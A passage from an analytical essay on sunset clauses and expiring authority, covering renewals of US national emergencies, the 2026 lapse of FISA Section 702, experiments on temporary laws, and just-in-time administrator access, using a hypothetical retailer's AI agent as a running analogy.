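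None of the five appears to have deprived a president of a power he still wanted. Under the pre-1976 rule, though, all five would probably still be in effect.

A possible sixth lapse shows that an expiry date matters little if everyone ignores it. President Obama renewed another Iran emergency, declared in March 1995, on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office. President Trump's next notice came on March 12, 2018. The Brennan Center counts Obama's one-year extension from January and concludes that the emergency "technically lapsed for two months". This is disputable, because the act counts from the March anniversary and each notice fell within the 90 days before it. Whether or not the emergency lapsed, Trump went on to issue four more orders under it, the latest in February 2026.

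### The reviews that Congress skipped

The National Emergencies Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. By November 2026, each chamber should have met 94 times for the 1979 Iran emergency alone. With 47 emergencies in force, each chamber should now consider 94 such votes a year.

Congress has almost entirely ignored this duty. Neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019, when both voted twice to end the one President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed both resolutions. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the February tariff emergencies, which suspended the deadline for a vote on them.

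The same act applies an end date and a periodic review to the same emergencies. Presidents have almost always renewed the emergencies that mattered to them before the end date, while Congress has missed nearly every review. A president who doesn't send a renewal notice loses the power, but missing a review has no consequences. Presidents want the power and most legislators have little to gain from challenging it, so the comparison is not a clean test of the two defaults, but it is still a poor record for a scheduled check that nothing enforces.

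Even if Congress did hold the reviews, it would have trouble ending an emergency. The 1976 act let Congress end one by a vote that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in 1983, and Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents therefore need two-thirds of both chambers unless the president agrees. Congress has succeeded once, when Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

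The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it. Each yearly renewal would need another vote. A Senate committee approved a version that year, and supporters have since reintroduced the bill, but Congress has not passed it.

The bill would make Congress, which granted the powers, responsible for renewing them. But the 2019 version exempted emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law presidents use for sanctions, and most of the 47 emergencies are of that kind. The exemption spares Congress dozens of votes a year on sanctions that few members oppose, and also lets the president renew most emergencies without Congress's approval.

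### What Congress won at earlier Section 702 deadlines

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. A court approved the procedures, but the agencies did not need an order for each target. They collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on what they find.

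The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. Reformers in both parties want to require a warrant for these searches.

Congress gave Section 702 an end date from the start. In 2012 it renewed the section for five years without changes. In January 2018 it added six years and required a court order before the FBI could read the results of certain searches in criminal cases. The 2024 renewal went further, forbidding searches meant only to find evidence of a crime and requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches about Americans. That year the House rejected a general requirement for warrants in a 212–212 tie.

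The agencies' supporters also used the 2024 deadline. Because the bill had to pass, each side could ask for something, and the resulting law tightened the rules for the FBI and widened the definition of the companies that the government could order to help with surveillance.

Reformers also won a shorter term. The 2024 renewal ran for two years, while earlier cycles had exceeded five, as Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*. Marquis reasonably thought that the success of the 2024 reforms might persuade Congress to extend the program in 2026 without further changes, but this turned out to be wrong.

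### Two short extensions and a lapse

Section 702's two-year term ended on April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months with no new limits, and Speaker Mike Johnson needed nearly every House Republican to vote for the extension. Twenty refused, according to The New York Times' *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026), and the four Democrats who supported it were too few to make up the difference. A five-year extension had also failed. Congress then passed a ten-day extension.

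The House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 on April 29, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). A few hours before the extended deadline, both chambers agreed to another extension of 45 days, which the House passed 261 to 111. Michigan Public (2026) attributed this second delay to the failure to agree on substantial reforms.

By June the argument had shifted to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal supporter, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who might have voted for renewal demanded that Trump reverse the choice. A procedural motion in the Senate failed 47 to 52, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day, for the first time since its enactment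 in 2008. McCarthy and Hill (2026) had expected the lapse in *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress rejects extension*.

Congress faced three deadlines in under eight weeks, and reformers won nothing at any of them. The short terms gave the parties more occasions to bargain but little time to write a law, and they meant that a dispute over a single appointment could decide the fate of the whole program. An end date gives leverage to whoever can block renewal, and that person may want something unrelated to the power being renewed.

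### Why collection continues until March 2027

The agencies did not stop collecting on June 13. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why:

1. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence drew up a certification. It described how agencies would choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collected.
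2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the certification and could approve it for up to a year. Lawmakers and congressional aides say that it last did so in March 2026, although the order itself remains secret.
3. With that approval, the government could send directives to communications companies, ordering them to help.
4. On June 12, Section 702 and the rest of its title dropped out of the law. But a transition clause in the 2008 act keeps any existing order, authorization or directive in effect until its own expiry date.
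5. The companies must therefore go on complying. They keep their protection against lawsuits, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they refuse.

The last Section 702 orders run out on March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With hundreds of thousands of targets, the agencies could meet that much higher standard for at most a small fraction of them.

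The certification derives its authority from the grant and outlasts it by 278 days. If the court had approved it on the day before the lapse, collection could have continued until June 2027. In general, a power can continue for its own term plus the longest term of anything its holder can issue under it.

Such a clause is reasonable because it keeps surveillance of a terrorist group from stopping abruptly when the Senate adjourns without renewing the law. But an abolished Texas agency has to spend its extra year closing down, whereas the intelligence agencies can carry on as before. Since the court approves procedures rather than individual targets, the agencies can presumably add new ones during that time.

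Some commentators thought that companies might balk anyway, or fear that they had lost their legal protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that a similar question came up in 2008, after the Protect America Act, a forerunner of Section 702, expired. That act also had a transition clause, and the court ruled that it could still force a company to obey a directive issued before the act expired.

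Politicians who wanted renewal described the lapse as an immediate danger. The Senate Republican Leader's *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA* quotes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, calling the threat level the "highest it's ever been". *The Hill* reported that remark two days after the lapse, when the agencies still had the same court orders as the week before. Other dangers may well have been growing, but the lapse had had little time to reduce the intelligence available to anyone.

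Supporters of the program also looked for another source of authority. A week before the deadline, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and other ways of watching them, and to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A lapse limits the holder less than it appears to if the holder can get much the same power from another source.

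The lapse also ended the title's requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting many Americans abroad. Before 2008, the attorney general's approval had been enough. Drafters could avoid losing such protections by putting the end date on a law's powers and leaving its safeguards in force.

### A renewal inside the defense bill

The court orders have in effect given Congress a second deadline. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the new Congress will take office about ten weeks before the orders run out. Supporters of Section 702 would rather settle the matter before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

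Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal before the new Congress, although he is in line to become the committee's chair. He told *The Hill* that if Congress waits until early 2027, it will pass "a very different 702". His warning is also good evidence that the end date has given reformers real influence. Senator Ron Wyden, who has pressed for a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that reform had never felt so close. Wyden opposes any renewal before January without major changes.

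Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which the group and 26 others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the defense-bill plan. They object partly on procedural grounds. A legislator who votes for a defense bill containing Section 702 has voted to renew the program, but may have wanted only to pay the troops. The retailer's owner would do something similar by clicking "renew all" because one of the 360 permissions keeps the warehouse open. As of November 20, the plan had not gone through and the dispute was unresolved.

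Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, whereas Section 702 expires if members fail to agree on renewing it, which can easily happen. This difference matters much more than the length of the term. Emergencies come up for renewal every year and almost never lapse, while Section 702 ran for several years at a time and eventually lapsed.

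The retailer can copy either arrangement. An agent that may renew its own permissions will probably keep nearly all of them, as presidents have done with emergency powers, and lose only those it no longer needs. The end dates will constrain the agent more if the owner decides on renewals, but the owner also has to watch what the agent can issue before its permissions expire. An agent with a one-month permission to create credentials that last a year can keep somebody's access open for thirteen months.

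## Whether a time limit makes power easier to obtain

An end date might also lead people to hand over more authority, because a temporary grant is easier to agree to than a permanent one. The retailer's owner might refuse to let the agent pay suppliers indefinitely but accept a three-month trial. If the owner then renews the trial every time it ends, the agent ends up with the indefinite permission that the owner would have refused at the start. The legal scholar Emily Berman calls this the "sunset paradox".

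Campaigners and legislators bargain as if end dates lower resistance to new powers. In March 2020 the British government asked Parliament for pandemic powers that included detaining people who might be infectious for up to 14 days. *The Guardian* wrote that the most important change to the bill would be a sunset clause. The bill passed in about four days, with a sunset clause included. In Ireland, a civil liberties group demanded an end date for a similar law and got it. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, describes both episodes. The critics won a real concession, but by pressing for end dates they may have lost a chance to narrow the powers themselves.

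### Asking people to approve temporary laws

In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran a randomized experiment in fall 2019 with 1,639 American adults from an online labor market. Each person read about one imaginary bill in Congress and rated it on a seven-point scale. The bill aimed either to reduce drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Each topic had a liberal, a neutral and a conservative version. For overdoses, the liberal bill legalized supervised places to take drugs, the neutral one trained police officers and paramedics, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession.

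Some people read nothing about how long the law would last. Others read that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read that it would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked, which is called a conditional sunset. There were 18 groups of about 91 people each.

Overall, sunset clauses made no measurable difference to support. The standard clause changed the average rating by less than a hundredth of a point and the conditional clause by about six hundredths. The results look different once one separates the participants and the bills by their politics:

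| Average support (1 to 7) | No end date | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative bills | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal bills | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals on liberal bills | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives on conservative bills | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Only liberals softened toward the other side's bills, although Underhill and Ayres had expected both camps to do so equally. The researchers call this a "sucker" effect, since one side compromises and the other does not reciprocate. They tried several explanations, including trust in science and living in a state that the other party controls, but none fully accounted for the difference. Conservatives' weaker faith in the end date may help explain it, since someone who expects routine renewal has no reason to treat an end date as a concession. Among people who read about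 a sunset clause, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep a law that had failed (3.60 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale).

The last row of the table shows that conservatives also liked conservative bills better with an end date, by nearly as much as liberals did. Those bills imposed criminal penalties or work requirements, whereas the liberal ones offered services. Another possible explanation, then, is that an end date makes a harsh measure easier for anyone to accept. If so, it would matter more for powers and restrictions than for benefits. This is only a guess, because the groups in that row had between 51 and 71 people and the increase was barely distinguishable from chance. The main finding is also fragile, since the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

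In three experiments from 2016, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues asked Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical means when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects (*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, 2020). In the first experiment, each of 1,206 people saw only one version of the policy. Among those who read about a new policy, 60.2% approved it for a limited time and 55.0% approved it permanently. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about 60 people judged the permanent version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

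The end date mattered more when people could compare options. In the third experiment, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it for one of three limited periods or approve it permanently. Of these, 43.8% chose a limited period, 38.7% rejected the policy and 17.5% approved it permanently. Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to the appeal of a middle option and warn that it could start a slippery slope.

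Most support for the temporary options probably came from people who would otherwise have approved something permanent. In the first two experiments, between 53% and 55% of people approved a new policy with no end date when they saw no alternative. In the third, total approval rose to about 61%, but approval of a permanent policy fell by more than 35 points. So for each person who moved from rejection to approval because of an end date, roughly four to six moved from a permanent policy to a temporary one. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different samples.

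The second experiment measured the same thing more directly. After 91 people had refused an open-ended policy, the researchers offered them a six-month version, and about ten accepted. Those acceptances would have raised total approval in the group from 53% to 58%, enough to decide a close vote.

The list of options also influenced the length of the term people chose. When the shortest option was six months, 12.6% of people chose one year, compared with 32.5% when one year was the shortest. Many of them seem to have picked the shortest option rather than the length they thought right, so a drafter who wants longer terms can leave out the short ones.

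The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that people tolerate extensions, is stronger. In the first experiment, 59.2% of people approved of the policy when it was new, but 74.8% approved when it was already in force. Whether it had been in force for six months or five years made little difference. Nobody told the participants whether the policy had worked, though some may have assumed it had. A trial in the retailer's firm could gain the same advantage within months, even if nobody had checked its results.

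### Bills in Congress and the Knesset

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) examines a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% of the bills had a time limit. Of those, 13% became law, compared with 5% of permanent bills. By these figures, bills with a time limit made up less than a third of the proposals but about half of the new laws.

The raw gap could understate or overstate the effect of a sunset clause. Sponsors may add end dates to bills that are in trouble, which would hide part of the effect. But routine renewals of popular programs also often have end dates, and they would pass anyway. To separate cause from selection, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children the legislator had. This works only if that number affects whether the legislator uses a sunset clause but has no other effect on the bill's chances.

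They estimate that a sunset clause raises the probability of passage by 60% on average, and by about 20% in a bill that already has one. The 60% is almost certainly a relative increase rather than 60 percentage points, since only 13% of the bills with time limits passed. It would raise a bill's chance from 5% to 8%, which is less than half of the raw gap. Even that estimate may be unreliable, because legislators with many children probably differ from their colleagues in age, religion and party, and any of these could affect a bill's chances in other ways.

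An end date can also help a bill pass without changing anybody's mind. The tax cuts of 2017 had an official cost of $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost about $2.2 trillion if many of them had not been due to expire. The lower figure helped the bill qualify for a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate, where the bill passed without any Democratic votes. In July 2025, before most of the cuts for individuals could expire, Congress made them permanent. A time limit can have the same effect in a firm where staff can approve a trial themselves but need the owner's consent for anything permanent.

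Bar-Siman-Tov reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that the share of temporary laws in Israeli legislation rose from 3.49% in the first Knesset (parliament) to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study have expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws almost never do. This counts against the sunset paradox, though a law may have been extended several times before it expired. The study also challenges the idea that temporary laws work as policy experiments, which let legislators learn before they commit.

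Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that legislators used some time limits because they suited the subject, for example when the circumstances were temporary, and others to get a bill past its opponents. The Israeli government used time limits to overcome objections from legislators and from within its own ranks, and to avoid close scrutiny by the press and the courts. Government bills with sunset clauses also passed significantly more often than government bills in general.

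Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit conclude that legislators should not use an end date merely to win agreement. That seems too strict, because two sides that disagree about what a law will do can reasonably try it for three years and look at the results. The compromise is much less fair when one side privately expects routine renewal and the other believes the law will end.

### More grants, but shorter ones

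There is also an economic reason to expect end dates to increase the number of grants. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) considers an interest group that gains *v* each year from a law and values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) to the group. A law that lasts *n* years with no chance of renewal is worth *v*(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, a five-year law is worth 41% as much as a permanent one.

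A lobby will therefore give less in donations or other support for a temporary law. Gersen points out that legislators could make up the difference by passing more laws, and that smaller groups could afford to lobby for them. He calls this reasoning highly speculative, but it also fits software. A vendor that offers a cheap three-month trial will find more customers than one that insists on a permanent contract.

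The number of grants in force at once matters for accumulated delegation, and it depends on how many the principal makes and how long they last. Without end dates, the retailer's agent holds 360 permissions after three years. The table shows how many it would hold at that point, just before the next renewals, if every permission instead ran for one year and the owner renewed the same share of them each time.

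| Extra permissions granted because they expire | Owner renews 75% | Owner renews 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 278 | 353 |
| 10% more | 305 | 388 |
| 60% more | 444 | 565 |

The second Israeli experiment would imply that end dates increase the number of grants by about 10%, while Fagan and Bilgel's estimate for Congress is 60%. If the owner renews three-quarters of the permissions, end dates reduce the total unless they lead to at least 30% more grants. If the owner renews nearly everything, an increase of 2% or 3% cancels the benefit. Presidents renew close to 98% of national emergencies.

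End dates limit the total more as the years pass, because some permissions keep lapsing while permanent ones would accumulate. Even with 60% more grants, the total would level off at 768 if the owner kept renewing three-quarters of them, and permanent permissions would pass that number in the seventh year. But the extra grants are worse on average than the rest, because the owner would have refused them without an end date, presumably for a reason.

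### What renewals can teach, and who benefits from them

Gersen regards it as partly an advantage that temporary laws are easier to pass, since legislators can try a policy before they know enough to commit to it. By the renewal date they usually know more. Trying a policy temporarily is most useful after a frightening event such as a terrorist attack, when people tend to overestimate the danger and politicians cannot wait. An end date lets politicians act at once and reconsider when the fear has faded.

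Renewal can also make lobbyists more honest. An industry often knows better than legislators what a law will do and has reason to hide the bad effects. It can mislead legislators and leave if it needs only one permanent law, but if it must come back in three years, they can punish it for misleading them. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can abandon a company that disappoints them.

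These benefits depend on legislators using what they learn. Congress repeatedly extended a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring. But in 1992 it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire. Gersen finds no general pattern and concludes that Congress treats some renewals as a formality and debates others as seriously as any permanent law.

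A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence. Companies may rush to collect a tax benefit before it ends, which makes the benefit look more effective than a permanent version would be. They may also put off costly changes that a temporary rule requires, hoping it will lapse, which makes a useful rule look like a failure. The retailer could run into the second problem if clerks saw no point in learning to work with an agent that might lose its permissions in March.

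The main reply to Gersen is that repeated bargaining also benefits organized interests and the politicians who deal with them. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, whose work Underhill and Ayres discuss, argues that expiring laws let legislators extract concessions from groups that fear losing a favored policy. Baugus and Bose found only weak evidence of this in state sunset reviews, but the incentive is clear in tax law. A company that would lose millions when a tax break ends knows the date and sends a representative to the hearing. The taxpayers who fund the break don't attend, because each would save only a few cents if it ended.

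The retailer's renewals would be similarly one-sided. The company that sells the agent profits from every permission and will have a flattering usage report ready before each one expires, while nobody has a financial reason to argue for letting a permission lapse.

### When a renewal becomes a real review

Molloy and colleagues find that sunset clauses in emergency laws have often been "remarkably ineffective". The Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had 16 sections due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress reauthorized the act several times. Molloy and colleagues say it did so after very limited evaluation, while Gersen describes the debate over the first renewal as particularly intense. Both may be right, because legislators can debate a power intensely before anyone has measured its effects.

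One remedy is to write the review into the original law. Molloy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of clause that can accompany an end date. Monitoring clauses require officials to collect data from the start, review clauses call for a check on how particular provisions work, and evaluation clauses call for a comparison of the whole law with its aims. Monitoring is easy to forget, and a reviewer who arrives in the last month of a five-year term cannot recover records that nobody kept.

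Molloy and colleagues also recommend that the law require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature. The report should arrive before the vote, as the staff report does in Texas. This would address a weakness exposed by the Israeli experiments, in which people were more willing to extend an existing policy even though they had no evidence that it worked.

Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, warns in a foreword to the report that a sunset clause can give legislators a false sense of security. They take much on trust the first time because they expect a later review, but then few attend the renewal debate. A temporary law can therefore receive less scrutiny than a permanent one would have.

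Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for each extension, or putting it through the full legislative process, so that legislators see it as a new decision. Either rule would counteract the advantage that a policy gains just by existing. It would also end more grants that people still need, and if Pierce is right about Congress, many of those would not be replaced.

The conditional sunset from the American experiment ties renewal to evidence more tightly. Underhill and Ayres describe two versions. In one, the law lapses if an evaluation finds that it failed, and legislators must still vote to renew it if it succeeded. In the other, a favorable evaluation renews the law automatically, so the value of this version depends on who does the evaluation. The experiment's hypothetical Medicaid bill left that decision to the department that runs Medicaid, which is far from independent.

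Participants in the experiment supported conditional sunsets about as much as standard ones, which suggests that drafters can add an evaluation without losing support. The larger obstacle is the work involved, since no small firm will commission an independent report on each of 360 permissions, as a legislature can for a surveillance law. The retailer's owner would have to save such reviews for the few permissions that could lead to serious harm, starting with the permission to pay suppliers.

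## Just-in-time access for administrators of computer systems

Many companies already treat the permissions of their computer administrators as dangerous enough to need special handling. An administrator can typically reset passwords, change security settings and give other people access. Administrators traditionally hold these powers even when they aren't using them, which security engineers call standing access. With just-in-time access, the system instead grants a permission when a task needs it and withdraws it automatically after a short time.

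Just-in-time access grants have far shorter terms than sunset laws. An administrator who activates a role every working day receives about 20 grants a month, while a Texas agency may go twelve years between sunset reviews.

### How standing access builds up

An employee who moves from payroll to marketing will complain if they can't open the marketing files they need on the first day, but nobody complains about still having access to the payroll files. After a few such moves, a long-serving employee can open almost everything. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, adds that applications are also introduced, retired and changed, so access rules go out of date even if no one changes jobs.

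Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is unnecessary. Their average answer was 22.8%. This is only a guess by ten people in Germany, but all had worked with large access systems for at least five years.

An unnecessary permission usually does no harm until someone steals the account and gains the permission with it. The strictest response is to aim for no standing access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA comes close to this in its security baseline for Microsoft's cloud services, which bars anyone from holding the most powerful roles permanently in an active state. CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a directive of December 2024, made the rule binding on federal civilian agencies from June 20, 2025, though an agency can depart from it if a responsible official accepts the risk and the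 agency explains why.

The baseline has exceptions for emergency accounts, which have to work when everything else has failed, and for some accounts used by software, because a program can't go through the steps of requesting a role. Many programs instead use short-lived tokens, which other software can renew for them. The exception for software is awkward because it leaves standing access with accounts that no person operates.

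The directive also automatically ends any CISA baseline that the agency fails to update within a year. If this one lapsed, the directive would no longer forbid standing access, so the sunset applies to a restriction.

### One request from start to finish

Microsoft sells a widely used just-in-time system called Privileged Identity Management. Suppose the retailer has grown enough to hire a technician, who needs to restore some deleted records on a Tuesday afternoon. With the settings described in Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, the request could go like this:

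1. Some time earlier, the owner made the technician eligible for the role. Eligibility carries none of the role's powers, only the right to ask for them.
2. The technician asks to activate the role and chooses how long to hold it. The owner has set a maximum, which can be anything from 1 to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, suggests two hours for a job that takes an hour and a half.
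3. The technician types a reason and perhaps the number of a support ticket.
4. The system asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It may skip this if the technician already gave one earlier in the session.
5. The request goes to an approver, who reads the reason and agrees.
6. The technician restores the records. When the two hours are up, the system withdraws the role, and nobody has to remember to do it.

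The owner can separately switch off the requirements to give a reason, pass an identity check and get approval. Microsoft warns that without approval, a role can become active within seconds, so a thief with the technician's stolen credentials could activate it almost as fast as the technician. The protection then depends on whether the thief can pass the identity check.

With good settings, just-in-time access greatly reduces the authority that is active at any moment. A technician who needs a role for two hours a week holds it for about 1% of the time, compared with 100% under standing access. But just-in-time access does not reduce the total authority a person can call on. A technician who is eligible for 30 roles will still be eligible for all 30 next year unless someone removes some of them.

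### Managers who confirm almost everything

The older way to shorten the list is the access review, in which managers periodically mark each permission their staff hold as one to keep or remove. Financial and health regulations often require these reviews. Once a year is usually enough, but Baumer and colleagues note that some organizations hold them every quarter because so many managers fail to take part.

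Groll reprints a study of one company's quarterly review that shows how managers behave when they do take part. It gave 855 reviewers a total of 71,464 decisions, or 84 each on average:

| Reviewers' answer | Permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No answer | 3,461 | 4.8% |

If the specialists' guess of 22.8% were right for this company, about 16,300 of the permissions would have been unnecessary, and the reviewers would have removed at most one in 18 of them. They probably did better than that, because a company that reviews permissions every quarter should have fewer unnecessary ones left to remove. Still, some of the decisions to keep permissions were plainly wrong. One manager marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left the company the month before, but a system administrator who didn't know this confirmed four other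 permissions for the same two people.

To look for more such errors, Groll and co-workers trained a model on each reviewer's decisions. They then had the models vote on other reviewers' decisions, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. In one large application, the method flagged 33 permissions that a reviewer had kept, and experts agreed that 30 of them should have been removed. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so 30 is the minimum number of such errors.

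Reviewers gave no answer on 3,461 permissions. Groll attributes such gaps to ordinary causes, such as illness and technical trouble. If permissions had expired by default, all of these would have lapsed, almost four times as many as the reviewers removed. By the specialists' estimate, only about 790 of them were unnecessary, and the other 2,700 or so belonged to people who needed them and would have had to ask for them back.

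### Why better screens help so little

Managers who review permissions have good reasons to approve them. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice when a manager removes a permission they need, and the manager takes the blame alone. Keeping a permission that should go usually has no visible effect, and the manager shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved it earlier.

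Reviewing is also hard work. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners, who described long lists, technical descriptions, frequent repetition and many exceptional cases. The researchers designed a screen that gave reviewers more of the context they lacked, and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 people. The new screen made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

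Baumer and colleagues tested different default answers in a review of access permissions. They asked 102 people, mostly students of business computing and IT security, to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half of the permissions were unnecessary, and a one-page description of each team's work gave participants enough information to judge every permission correctly. One group started with "keep" selected for every permission, another with "remove", and a third with nothing selected.

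| Answer already selected | Permissions removed | Unnecessary ones kept | Needed ones removed | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 20 | 8 | 26 |
| Keep | 66 | 21 | 7 | 19 |
| Remove | 77 | 16 | 13 | 21 |

(The two columns of errors follow from the averages that the study reports.)

All three groups removed fewer than the correct 80, although no real colleague would have lost anything. Starting from "remove" changed about one decision in sixteen, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Baumer and colleagues rate the "remove" group slightly worse at clearing out unnecessary permissions, because on average these made up a larger share of what each person kept. That average is hard to interpret, since one person in the group kept nothing.

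One person in the "remove" group left "remove" on all 160 lines, and someone in the "keep" group left "keep" on every line. Most people considered the permissions and changed the default when they disagreed with it. The six people who finished within six minutes were less accurate on average, by the study's measure, than they would have been if they had left every permission alone.

The participants were students who had 160 decisions to make and a clear answer sheet. A department head with a deadline and a thousand lines of cryptic role names will pay less attention, so the default probably matters more in real companies. Preselecting "remove" is also milder than true expiry, because everyone in the experiment had to finish the review.

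### How a short term becomes routine

With just-in-time access, an approver considers one role at a time, when somebody wants to use it, instead of a long list of roles. The person requesting the role knows what it is for, and the approver can ask about a task happening that day. The system can also record each activation, so at the next review a manager can see that a technician hasn't used a role since spring.

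But a company can own such a system and get little from it. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) lists weaknesses that the firm often finds when it tests clients' defenses. Some clients have paid for a license that includes the just-in-time feature but don't use it, and their most powerful roles stay permanent. Others use it for the best-known role but leave equally dangerous ones permanent. Sometimes a client cites the feature as a reason to skip other protections. Compass Security gives no counts, and firms that pay for a security test may not be typical, so the findings are better evidence of how adoption goes wrong than of how widespread it is.

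Access terms tend to lengthen. Compass Security recommends a maximum of two to four hours for the most powerful roles, but found that many clients allow more than four. Users could choose a shorter time for each task, but often leave the setting unchanged.

For everyday roles, such as managing staff accounts at a help desk, Compass Security recommends access that lasts 10 to 12 hours and needs no approval, because constant requests would tire the approvers without adding much security. This is sensible, but a help-desk worker who activates a role for 12 hours every morning has it during all working hours, so the expiry protects the firm only at night and on weekends.

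When no approval is required, the person who wants the power also decides whether to have it, as the president does with national emergencies. The only remaining obstacle is the written reason, which is easy to get around. Microsoft's system accepts a ticket number without checking that the ticket exists. A technician can also paste in last week's reason, which may still be accurate. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had required reviewers to write a note on each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks in every box.

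A bigger gap is that eligibility may never expire. Microsoft lets a company either set an end date on eligibility or make it permanent. If it is permanent, technicians must still request the role each time they need it, but nobody is prompted to review whether they should remain eligible. A technician who moves to sales might stay eligible for years, which is how standing access built up in the first place. An end date prompts that review, provided that someone other than the technician makes the decision. Users can request an extension themselves, and a senior administrator can grant one.

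An administrator whose role lasts two hours can also grant authority that outlasts it, since the most powerful roles are commonly used to assign roles to other people, and some settings allow those assignments to be permanent. The CISA baseline guards against this by banning permanent assignments and requiring agencies to make all assignments to highly privileged roles through a system that can enforce such limits. People who control the activation rules can also weaken them, so Microsoft advises companies to treat those people as highly privileged too.

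The same baseline forbids agencies to make passwords expire, because the US standards institute NIST and others found that forced changes make accounts less secure. People who have to change passwords often tend to add a digit to the old one. A new password also renews the account without anyone checking whether its owner still needs it, so the requirement takes effort every few months but doesn't reduce access.

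### Why federal agencies moved away from a three-year end date

The US government has also moved in the other direction, replacing an end date with continuous review when deciding whether its computer systems are safe enough to run. Agencies used to have to reauthorize the security of every system every three years, which required a senior official to review the evidence and formally accept the risk of operating the system. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* described the requirement as 14 years old when NIST published guidance on replacing it in June 2014.

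In November 2013, the White House budget office gave agencies until 2017 to set up continuous monitoring and told NIST to write the criteria for a new kind of approval, called ongoing authorization. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) set out those criteria. An agency could switch once it had a monitoring program in place and the responsible official had approved the move, as FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014) explained. The official would then review the monitoring results at set intervals and whenever an event called for it. The authorization would continue between reviews, so a system no longer needed a full new approval just because three years had passed.

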